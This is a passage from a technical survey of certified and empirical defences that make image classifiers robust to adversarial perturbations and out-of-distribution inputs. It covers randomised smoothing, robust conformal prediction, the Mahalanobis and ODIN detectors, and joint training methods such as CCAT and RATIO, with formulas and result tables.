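| CIFAR-10, SVHN | GOOD, 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| | ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | Outlier exposure | 77.3% | 0.923 | 0.000 | 0 |
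| | ProoD | 77.2% | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Animals, flowers | Outlier exposure | 97.1% | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0 |
| | ProoD | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of outlier exposure and its detection performance on clean inputs, and adds a guarantee. On every unfamiliar dataset tested, the AUROC under attack was within 0.014 of the guaranteed AUROC, so no attack within this budget can lower it much further.

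A guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 is hardly better than guessing, and a useful guarantee at a fixed threshold is even harder to obtain. If an outlier's confidence is certified to be at most 89% under attack, it ranks below a familiar image with 99% confidence, which helps the guaranteed AUROC. But if the threshold is 80%, the certificate doesn't rule out accepting the outlier. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method at the time, including ProoD, provided a useful guaranteed limit on the share of attacked outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

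ProoD also avoids the overconfidence of ordinary ReLU networks far from the data. The weights in the discriminator's last layer are all negative, and the ReLU features they multiply are never negative. Far out along a ray, these features grow in proportion to the distance, so the logit falls without limit. For example, let the logit be $4 - 2h$ for a single feature $h$. At $h = 1$, the discriminator assigns a probability of 88% to the input being in-distribution. Ten times further out, where $h = 10$, the logit is −16 and the combined confidence is $1/K$ to six decimal places. The proof requires that some features keep growing along the ray, which was true in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

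### Smoothing a score with noise

Interval bounds have to pass through every layer, which limits the networks they suit. Randomised smoothing needs only a network's outputs. It adds Gaussian noise $v$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and averages the probability of each class:

$$G_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[p_k(x + v)\bigr]$$

If two images are close together, their noisy copies are largely the same, so the averages can't differ much. If an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in $L_2$ distance, then

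$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(G_k(x)) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Bigr) \;\le\; G_k(x') \;\le\; \Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(G_k(x)) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Bigr)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With a budget half the size of the noise, a smoothed confidence of 30% on an unfamiliar image can rise to 49% at most. The guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier. In practice one estimates the average from a sample, often of thousands of noisy copies, so there is also a small chance that the stated limit is wrong.

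The same formula limits how much an attacker can worsen calibration. Suppose the smoothed classifier is 90% confident on each image in a familiar group and 90% accurate across the group. An attacker with the same budget can only move its confidence on each image to between 78% and 96%. The predicted class keeps more than half the probability, so no predicted label changes and accuracy stays at 90%. The gap between accuracy and average confidence therefore can't exceed 12 percentage points.

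*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to OOD detection. For inputs with a smoothed confidence $p$ above 1/2, its theorem limits the confidence under attack to $p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ for perturbations smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. At $p = 0.6$ the limit is about 0.8, but above about $p = 0.66$ it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

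The theorem also doesn't cover inputs with $p$ of 1/2 or less, which matter most because a good detector gives unfamiliar images low confidence. Franco and colleagues gave all these inputs a score of 0 without proving any limit for them. They also scored familiar images at their upper limits, which makes those images easier to tell apart from unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10 their method had a "guaranteed" $L_2$ AUROC of 0.890, against 0.524 for ProoD, but these numbers are not guarantees in the sense that GOOD's are.

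Franco and colleagues' full system, DISTRO, puts a diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier to remove noise, and keeps ProoD's discriminator. This raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 under $L_\infty$ attack from 0.642 to 0.832. The guaranteed $L_\infty$ AUROC stayed at about 0.595 because it comes from the discriminator alone, so the improvement is measured but not proved. When they retrained both systems on the same type of network, the improvement was smaller, from 0.646 to 0.717. They note that the randomness of diffusion makes standard attacks much less effective, so a better attack might remove more of the gain.

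The gains of a more recent smoothing method have also been measured but not proved. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, which scores 25 noisy copies of each image with any existing detector. It takes the median score and adds a bonus if the median is high enough and the scores vary little. On CIFAR-10, with unfamiliar images perturbed by up to 8/255, ROSS raised the AUROC of plain confidence from 0.038 to 0.527. The best version, built on a different score, reached 0.588.

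More noise buys robustness at the expense of clean detection. These are the AUROCs for one version of ROSS on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Clean | Unfamiliar images attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

Most of the attacks in these tests followed the gradient of the original score and ignored the noise. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, aimed at ROSS itself, and found it weaker than the ordinary attacks. An attacker who knows about ROSS can still use an ordinary attack, so this result suggests that the adaptive attack was badly tuned.

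A median of noisy scores can be certified in principle, but not at this budget, which on CIFAR-10 allows an $L_2$ distance 17 times the usual noise of 0.1. Proving that an attack can't raise the median above some threshold would require showing that fewer than one in $10^{67}$ noisy copies of the original image score above that threshold.

### Sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, rather than a single label with a confidence. It works with any classifier, calibrated or not.

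The method needs some labelled images that the classifier didn't train on. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so bad predictions score high. Suppose nine such images score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. For a 90% hit rate, the threshold is the ninth-lowest score, 0.60. A new image's set then contains every label with a score of at most 0.60, which means a probability of at least 40%. If the classifier gives 55% to "cat", 42% to "dog" and 3% to "fox", the set is {cat, dog}.

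If the new image comes from the same distribution as the other nine, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The set omits the correct label only if that score comes last, which happens one time in ten. The 90% guarantee is an average over images, so the rate may be lower for a particular class.

An attacker breaks the symmetry by perturbing the new image but not the nine others. Lowering the probability of "cat" from 55% to 30% raises that label's score to 0.70, and the correct label drops out of the set. Gendler, Weng and colleagues measured this effect in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022). The target hit rate was 90%, but under PGD attacks the actual rate fell to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. The $L_2$ budgets were only 0.125 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet.

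Their remedy is to smooth the score and raise the threshold. Let $S(x, y)$ be the original score of label $y$, and define

$$\tilde{S}(x, y) = \Phi^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{v}[S(x + v, y)]\bigr)$$

A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can raise $\tilde S$ by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$. If the correct label's score was below the threshold before the attack, it is below the threshold plus $\varepsilon/\sigma$ afterwards. Raising the threshold by this amount therefore restores the 90% coverage against every attack within the budget.

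Gendler and colleagues usually set the noise to twice the budget, so $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is 0.5. If we treat 0.60 in the example as the threshold for the averaged score, the new threshold is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.60) + 0.5) = 0.77$. A label is now included if its average probability is at least 23%, down from 40%. The set for the attacked image again includes "cat", at 30%, but the sets for other images gain some wrong labels.

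### How large the sets become

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a gap in this guarantee. Nobody can compute the average over all noise exactly, and Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 64 or 256 noisy copies without allowing for the error. Bounding the error for the whole calibration set is difficult because, even with 99.9% certainty about each of 10,000 images, the chance that every estimate is within its error bound could be as low as 0.005%.

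Yan and colleagues repaired the proof by using the estimate as the score, so they need to bound the sampling error only for the new image. With 256 noisy copies, the allowance for this error is 0.116, and it applies once before the attack and once after it. In the example, this raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.97, so any label with a probability of at least 3% is included. If the threshold started at 0.65, every label would be included.

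That is what happened on all three datasets. The repaired method had a valid guarantee but put every label in every set. Yan and colleagues then changed the scores in ways that keep the proof intact:

- They transformed the scores so that fewer of them lie just above the threshold. Raising the threshold then lets in fewer extra labels.
- They trained the classifier with the conformal procedure built into its loss.
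- On ImageNet, they used a tighter bound on the sampling error.

The table gives the average number of labels per set for a 90% guarantee, with the same budgets as before.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | ImageNet (1,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired method alone | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| With transformed scores | 2.3 | 26.1 | 1,000 |
| Best combination | 2.3 | 18.3 | 59.1 |

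A set of two or three labels out of ten is useful, but with a set of 59 out of 1,000, someone still has to do most of the choosing. More computation shrinks the sets a little. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced the average size on CIFAR-10 from 2.3 labels to 1.8. The guarantee covers only whether the set contains the right label, so an attacker who can't remove that label may still be able to add many wrong ones.

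Later researchers have tried to make the sets smaller or easier to compute. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) weakens the guarantee to cover only most perturbations drawn from some distribution, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who picks the worst one. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) replaces smoothing with network verifiers, which compute guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. Verifiers work for distances other than $L_2$, but they are practical only for simpler networks and small perturbations. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) keeps smoothing but uses a quantile of the noisy scores instead of their average, and needs only about 70 to 110 noisy copies.

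Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number of noisy copies to one, with sets of similar size. They apply the smoothing formula to the hit rate instead of the scores. If the sets contain the right label for 96.3% of clean images with added noise and $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is 0.5, the rate under attack is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.963) - 0.5)$, or 90%. To guarantee 90%, one therefore calibrates for 96.3%, without estimating any average. The guarantee holds on average over the noise, so the attacker must not know the noise in advance. An attacker can break the guarantee if the system reuses the same noise.

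### A confidence threshold that holds on average

The same three researchers applied a similar idea to single labels in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). Smoothing can certify that an attack hasn't changed a label, but this takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a rule that takes little compute and can be as simple as accepting a prediction whose confidence exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using a small set of clean, unlabelled images for which they do compute the certificate. This guarantees that, on average, the rule will accept a label changed by an attack on at most 5% of future inputs.

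On ImageNet, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of the images. ProxC accepted 56.1%, and its check took one run instead of 1,950, though choosing the label still took 50 runs. Using the full certificate only for images that ProxC rejected raised the share to 72.4%, at an average of 779 runs per check.

The 5% is a share of all inputs, so the guarantee allows up to 8.9% of the accepted ones to have a changed label. It is also an average over images, whereas a smoothing certificate applies to each image separately. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that every input, before any attack, comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. Robust conformal prediction relies on the same assumption, so neither guarantee covers OOD inputs. No label in the set would be right for such an input.

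## Can one method handle both adversarial and OOD inputs?

One network can handle both kinds of input reasonably well, at least on small images and with small perturbations. The clearest example is RATIO, a 2020 training method. A network trained with it kept 70.5% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and distinguished perturbed OOD images from in-distribution ones with an AUROC of 0.843. Some other methods proposed for both tasks need different settings for each, or a separately trained network. Researchers also disagree about what a network should do with an adversarial example.

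### Should a network refuse to label a perturbed cat?

Malinin and Gales argue for a single method by treating adversarial examples as OOD inputs that lie off the manifold of natural images. A network that was uncertain about everything outside its training distribution would flag both photographs of unknown objects and attacked photographs of known ones, without anyone having to list the attacks in advance. An attacker would need to change the predicted label without changing any measure of uncertainty.

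The main objection to using one method is that the two kinds of input call for different responses. The network should refuse to label an unknown object, because none of its labels is right, but it should still label a slightly perturbed image of a cat as a cat. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) accordingly counts an altered image as an adversarial example only if its original class is still unambiguous. Refusing every perturbed image would also help an attacker who wants to cause refusals.

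Refusal looks like the easier goal, but Tramèr's theorem limits how much easier it can be.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) examines 16 OOD detectors that work with an already trained classifier, and reports that such detectors have difficulty recognising adversarial examples made with PGD as outliers. This fits the earlier evidence that an attack can give an image features typical of the wrong class.

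### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score as a single framework for both tasks. It starts from the features $f(x)$ that a trained classifier computes. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ training images, they calculate the mean of the features, and then one covariance matrix that all classes share:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top$$

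The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how the features vary together. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured relative to this normal variation:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An input 2 away from the nearest mean along the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1. An input only 0.5 away along the second has a squared distance of (0.5/0.1)² = 25, so it is far more suspicious.

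Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by noting that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier may be distributed this way. Sharing the covariance also has a practical advantage, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and the ResNet's last layer has 512 features, so a separate covariance matrix for each class could not be inverted.

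Two additions improve the score. The first is a gradient step that moves the image slightly towards its nearest class before the detector scores it again:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x M(x)\bigr)$$

This is the FGSM step, used here to make the image look more familiar. The method applies it to every image, which tends to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The second addition is to compute a score $M_\ell$ at several layers, each with its own means, covariance and gradient step. The final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$, with the weights $\alpha_\ell$ fitted by logistic regression on examples of good and bad inputs.

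The table shows what each part contributed for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Detector | SVHN images detected |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% |
| With several layers | 91.5% |
| With the gradient step | 92.3% |
| With both | 96.4% |

In this test, Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on 1,000 images from each of the two datasets it had to separate, so the tuning data included SVHN images. Since a defender rarely knows what unfamiliar inputs will look like, they also tried tuning it on familiar images and FGSM adversarial examples made from them. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this reduced detection of SVHN images from 91.9% to 41.9%, and of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, from 90.9% to 56.6%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN detection fell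 only from 90.8% to 89.6%.

Even the 41.9% detection rate was better than the 20.3% from plain confidence. But the drop of 50 percentage points shows that, although both tasks use the same formula, the settings that best detect FGSM can be quite different from those that best detect unfamiliar objects.

### What the score measures

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the Mahalanobis score mostly measures something other than how well an input fits its predicted class. They ranked the directions in the 512-dimensional feature space of a CIFAR-10 ResNet by how much the familiar data vary along them. A classifier that used only the nine directions with the most variation was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

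For detection, the order was reversed. With SVHN as the unfamiliar data and features from the last layer only, the full score had an AUROC of 0.939. The 503 directions that are nearly useless for classification reached 0.941 alone, and the first nine reached 0.881. Measuring the distance to the mean of all training images, ignoring the classes, also gave 0.939.

The algebra helps to explain this. Expanding the squared distance gives

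$$f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in a softmax. A detector keeps this term, which grows quickly when an input deviates along a direction in which familiar images hardly vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that both SVHN images and FGSM examples vary more than familiar images along these directions, so one score can detect both.

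This is a weak basis for security. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded a detector that relied on low-variance directions in pixel space, and attacks on the Mahalanobis score push its AUROC well below 0.5.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also combined the class-free version of the score with ODIN, a detector based on confidence. For a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, this raised the AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet images from 0.741 to 0.863, when neither detector had been tuned on that dataset. But adding ODIN to a detector of adversarial examples made that detector more fragile on unseen data. They had expected this because attacks manipulate confidence directly.

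### Gradient steps that help the defender

Lee and colleagues took the idea of a gradient step from ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature $T$, uses the highest softmax probability $S(x)$ as its score, and moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the score. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 95% of CIFAR-10 images accepted as familiar, this cut the share of Tiny-ImageNet images also accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

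With only two classes, temperature can't change how a detector ranks inputs, but with more classes it can. When $T$ is very large,

$$S(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\Bigr)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of all $K$ logits. The detector then ranks inputs by how far the highest logit is above the average, instead of by how far it is above its closest rivals. Take an image with logits (8, 7, 0) and another with (4, 0, 0). Ordinary confidence is 73% for the first and 96% for the second. But the highest logit is 3 above the average in the first image and only 2.7 above it in the second, so ODIN ranks the first as more familiar. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, the resulting scores are all close to $1/K$ and may no longer mean anything as confidence.

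To a first approximation, the gradient step raises $\log S$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's components. Inputs around which the score climbs steeply therefore get a larger increase, and ODIN, Liang and colleagues' method, works if these inputs tend to be in-distribution.

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the step in the opposite direction. Their method, PRO, replaces a score $g$ with the lowest value it can find nearby:

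$$g^*(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

PRO takes a few gradient steps that reduce the score and keeps the lowest score it reaches. It relies on the observation that small perturbations lower the scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones. Chen, Yeh and colleagues argue that ODIN's step, which raises the score, is counterproductive for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. A familiar image's confidence can barely rise from 99%, while an unfamiliar image's can rise much further from 70%, so the step can narrow the gap between them.

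They compared the methods on two CIFAR-10 networks, one ordinary and one chosen for its robustness. "Accepted" is the share of CIFAR-100 images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. The AUROC is an average over six unfamiliar datasets. Generalised entropy is a score based on how spread out the class probabilities are. The nearest-neighbour detector uses distances to the features of training images.

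| Detector | Ordinary, accepted | Ordinary, AUROC | Robust, accepted | Robust, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 77.0% | 0.863 | 75.5% | 0.788 |
| Confidence | 53.1% | 0.898 | 44.9% | 0.916 |
| Confidence with PRO | 38.2% | 0.901 | 30.9% | 0.916 |
| Generalised entropy | 58.8% | 0.903 | 60.0% | 0.921 |
| Generalised entropy with PRO | 37.4% | 0.918 | 29.6% | 0.950 |
| Nearest neighbours | 37.6% | 0.922 | 45.5% | 0.933 |

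PRO helped on both networks, but it beat the nearest-neighbour detector on average only on the robust one. Chen, Yeh and colleagues give a theoretical reason why adversarial training should help. If the average worst-case training loss on familiar images is below $E$, the network's average worst-case confidence on them is above $e^{-E}$, which is about 61% for a loss of 0.5. This bound doesn't cover unfamiliar images, so PRO can lower the network's confidence on them further.

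The experiment doesn't really test this argument. The researchers describe the robust network as adversarially trained, but they took it from a ranking of robustness to common corruptions, such as noise and blur, rather than to attacks. The gains also shrank on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, PRO raised generalised entropy's AUROC on similar-looking datasets only from 0.813 to 0.814 for an ordinary network and from 0.819 to 0.825 for a robust one. On ImageNet, other kinds of detector did better.

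In principle, PRO could also resist attacks on the detector. If its perturbation budget were at least as large as the attacker's, its search from a perturbed OOD image would include the original image. If it also found the lowest score in that search, the perturbed image couldn't score higher than the original did without PRO. But a few gradient steps aren't guaranteed to find the lowest score, and the tests used unperturbed OOD images.

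### Four ways to train for both

Other researchers train the network itself to behave well on both kinds of input. Their methods differ in the output they aim for:

| Method | Perturbed cat | Unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| Prior Networks | "Cat", with little evidence | No class favoured, little evidence |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | Nearly equal probabilities | No explicit target |
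| Joint energy-based models | No explicit target | Low density |
| RATIO | "Cat", with high confidence | Equal probabilities |

**Prior Networks.** These are the Dirichlet-based models that output a count $\alpha_k$ for each class. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, train them to match target counts. For a familiar image, the target is 101 for the right class and 1 for every other class. For an OOD image, every target count is 1. The objective is

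$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\,\text{KL}\bigl(\text{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\beta^{(y)})\bigr) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\,\text{KL}\bigl(\text{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

where $\beta^{(y)}$ holds the target counts for label $y$ and $\gamma$ weights the OOD data.

An earlier version of the objective put the target and the prediction in the opposite order in the divergence, which made familiar but ambiguous images look OOD. If half of a set of similar images are labelled "cat" and half "dog", the target counts are (101, 1) and (1, 101). The earlier objective pushed the network to cover both targets with a broad distribution that has little evidence behind it. The reversed objective averages the counts to (51, 51), which represents plenty of evidence for an even split.

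This cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.7% to 7.5%, slightly better than an ordinary network's 8.0%. The AUROC for detecting SVHN images was 0.982, compared with 0.895 for an ensemble of five networks. But the results depended on the OOD images used in training. A CIFAR-100 network trained with Tiny-ImageNet images detected LSUN scenes perfectly, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was only 0.578, well below the ensemble's 0.765.

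To detect attacks, Malinin and Gales replace the OOD images in training with FGSM examples, and set the target to 2 for the right class and 1 for each of the others. With ten classes, this gives the right class a target probability of 18%, compared with 92% for a clean image. They therefore test attack detection and OOD detection on separate networks.

They then attacked this network with an iterative method that swaps the probabilities of the two most likely classes, which changes the label but leaves the prediction looking as confident as before. They measured the joint success rate, which is the share of attacks that both change the label and evade detection. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equaled the share of clean images rejected. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 30 out of 255, the rate for this network was 0.25 after 1,000 steps. It reached the maximum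 of 0.5 for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and dropout versions of both.

That is a real improvement, but at a joint success rate of 0.25 the detector still rejects a quarter of clean images and misses a quarter of attacks. The attack may also have been weaker than it could be, because it targeted the class probabilities, while the detector used mutual information, which also depends on the total evidence. Malinin and Gales tried to attack the full set of counts but found this harder to optimise. Kopetzki and colleagues later defeated a Prior Network by attacking its uncertainty estimate, though that network was trained on OOD images and not on attacks.

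**Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT).** Ordinary adversarial training demands high confidence everywhere within the budget and says nothing about inputs beyond it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that a network can't sensibly extend high confidence to arbitrary regions, but can extend low confidence. They therefore train it to become unsure as a perturbation grows. For an attacked image with perturbation $\delta$, the target is a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities:

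$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Bigl(1 - \min\Bigl(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

Here $\text{onehot}(y)$ gives the correct class a probability of 1. With $\rho = 10$ and ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 41% when the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, and barely above 10% when it uses half. Each training batch is half clean images and half attacked ones. The attack maximizes the confidence of any wrong class, because the system rejects low-confidence predictions. At test time, the confidence threshold is set so that at most 1% of correctly classified clean images fall below it.

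A toy example shows why this can preserve accuracy. Suppose that 70% of inputs are cats, all at 0, and 30% are dogs, all at $\varepsilon$. Ordinary adversarial training requires the network to label each point both "cat" and "dog", so it misclassifies at least 30% of inputs. CCAT requires only low confidence on perturbed inputs, and Stutz and colleagues prove that it can classify every clean input correctly.

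They trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks. They reported greater robustness than ordinary adversarial training to larger $L_\infty$ perturbations and to $L_2$, $L_1$ and $L_0$ attacks, as well as better accuracy on clean images. The model also had low confidence on "distal" adversarial examples, which start from noise instead of a real image. These are OOD inputs, but a narrower test than photographs of unknown objects.

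Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT with adaptive attacks that maximise the confidence in a wrong class. They ran seven attacks for each type of perturbation, some with 50 restarts or 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each image. Most detectors have faced much less demanding tests. CCAT needs strong attacks because its confidence is nearly flat close to the largest allowed perturbation, and similar flatness had hidden the weaknesses of ATOM and ACET from gradient attacks. An attacker can also easily make CCAT refuse an input, since it is trained to be unsure about perturbed images even when the perturbation is small.

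**Joint energy-based models (JEM).** A softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use that level to represent how probable the image itself is. *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (2022), which draws on the same idea, gives the formula

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k} e^{z_k(x)}$$

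where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to one. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but makes the image 148 times more probable. Training maximises $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$, so the network learns to classify images and to recognise what images from its training data look like. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that this improved calibration, robustness and OOD detection at once.

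Later results weakened the claim of robustness. Augustin and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a released model, JEM-0, and measured 40.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, well below what adversarial training achieves. The model's AUROC on clean OOD images was 0.750, compared with 0.942 for an ordinary network. They appear to have used the model's confidence as the detection score, so using its density instead might give better results on clean images.

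**RATIO.** Augustin and colleagues' own method trains on attacked familiar images and attacked outliers together:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}} \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}} \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_o} L(\theta, x+\delta, \text{uniform})$$

The second term's target is an equal probability for every class. This objective is nearly the same as ALOE's, but it uses $L_2$ distance and a larger budget for outliers ($\varepsilon_o = 1$) than for familiar images ($\varepsilon_i = 0.25$ or 0.5). The table gives the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, with a budget of 0.5 for attacks on familiar images and 1 for attacks on OOD images.

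| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | OOD AUROC, clean | OOD AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| JEM-0 | 92.8% | 40.5% | 0.750 | 0.146 |
| RATIO, budget 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |
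| RATIO, budget 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 0.956 | 0.836 |

Training for each goal also helped with the other. Training on attacked outliers made the network better at labelling attacked familiar images. Even ACET, which never trains on attacked familiar images, labelled 52.3% of them correctly. Augustin and colleagues explain that a network trained on attacked outliers learns not to let meaningless patterns change its confidence, and that this carries over to familiar images. The outliers also act as extra training data, which reduces overfitting.

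RATIO is therefore good evidence that one network can classify perturbed images and reject unknown objects. But the test was fairly mild. Its $L_2$ budget of 1 is smaller than the 1.7 allowed by the usual limit of 8/255, and changes each pixel value by about 4.6 out of 255 if spread evenly. The OOD test also left in-distribution images unperturbed. ALOE did worse than guessing when others attacked both in-distribution and OOD images with larger perturbations, and RATIO may have the same weakness because its objective is similar. On CIFAR-100, RATIO's smaller-budget version had an AUROC of 0.869 on clean OOD images and 0.545 on attacked ones. Its clean accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 81.5% for an ordinary network.

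### Does adversarial training help by itself?

In an experiment by Augustin and colleagues, adversarial training without outliers made OOD detection worse on clean images but better on attacked ones. It didn't improve calibration, since the calibration error after temperature scaling was 1.0% for the ordinary network and 2.2% for the adversarially trained one.

A much larger comparison also found that adversarial training weakens clean OOD detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 OOD detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. The table gives average results for some of the classifiers trained against PGD.

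| Training budget | Accuracy | Calibration error | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 3.5% | 0.889 |
| $L_2$, 0.5 | 73.2% | 1.6% | 0.875 |
| $L_2$, 1 | 70.5% | 3.4% | 0.860 |
| $L_2$, 3 | 62.9% | 9.1% | 0.799 |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 54.6% | 13.3% | 0.706 |

Calibration on clean images improved with small budgets and became much worse with large ones. Krumpl and colleagues report that adversarial training narrows the gaps between logits, which would explain this pattern if the narrowing first corrects overconfidence and then makes the network underconfident. OOD detection got worse as the budget grew. Detectors based on confidence declined the most as accuracy fell, while those based on distances between features declined less.

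These tests used unperturbed OOD images, so they can show whether adversarial training makes detection worse on ordinary inputs, but not how much it helps when someone attacks the detector. The particular combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone, so it matters which detector is paired with which network.

Robustness and calibration are still connected. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that a network's confidence is more likely to be wrong on inputs that are easy to attack. They used attacks to find where the network was likely to be overconfident, rather than training it to withstand them. The easier a training image was to attack, the more they softened its label, so that the network might aim for 90% confidence instead of 100%. This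 improved calibration, including on shifted data, and also worked for ensembles.
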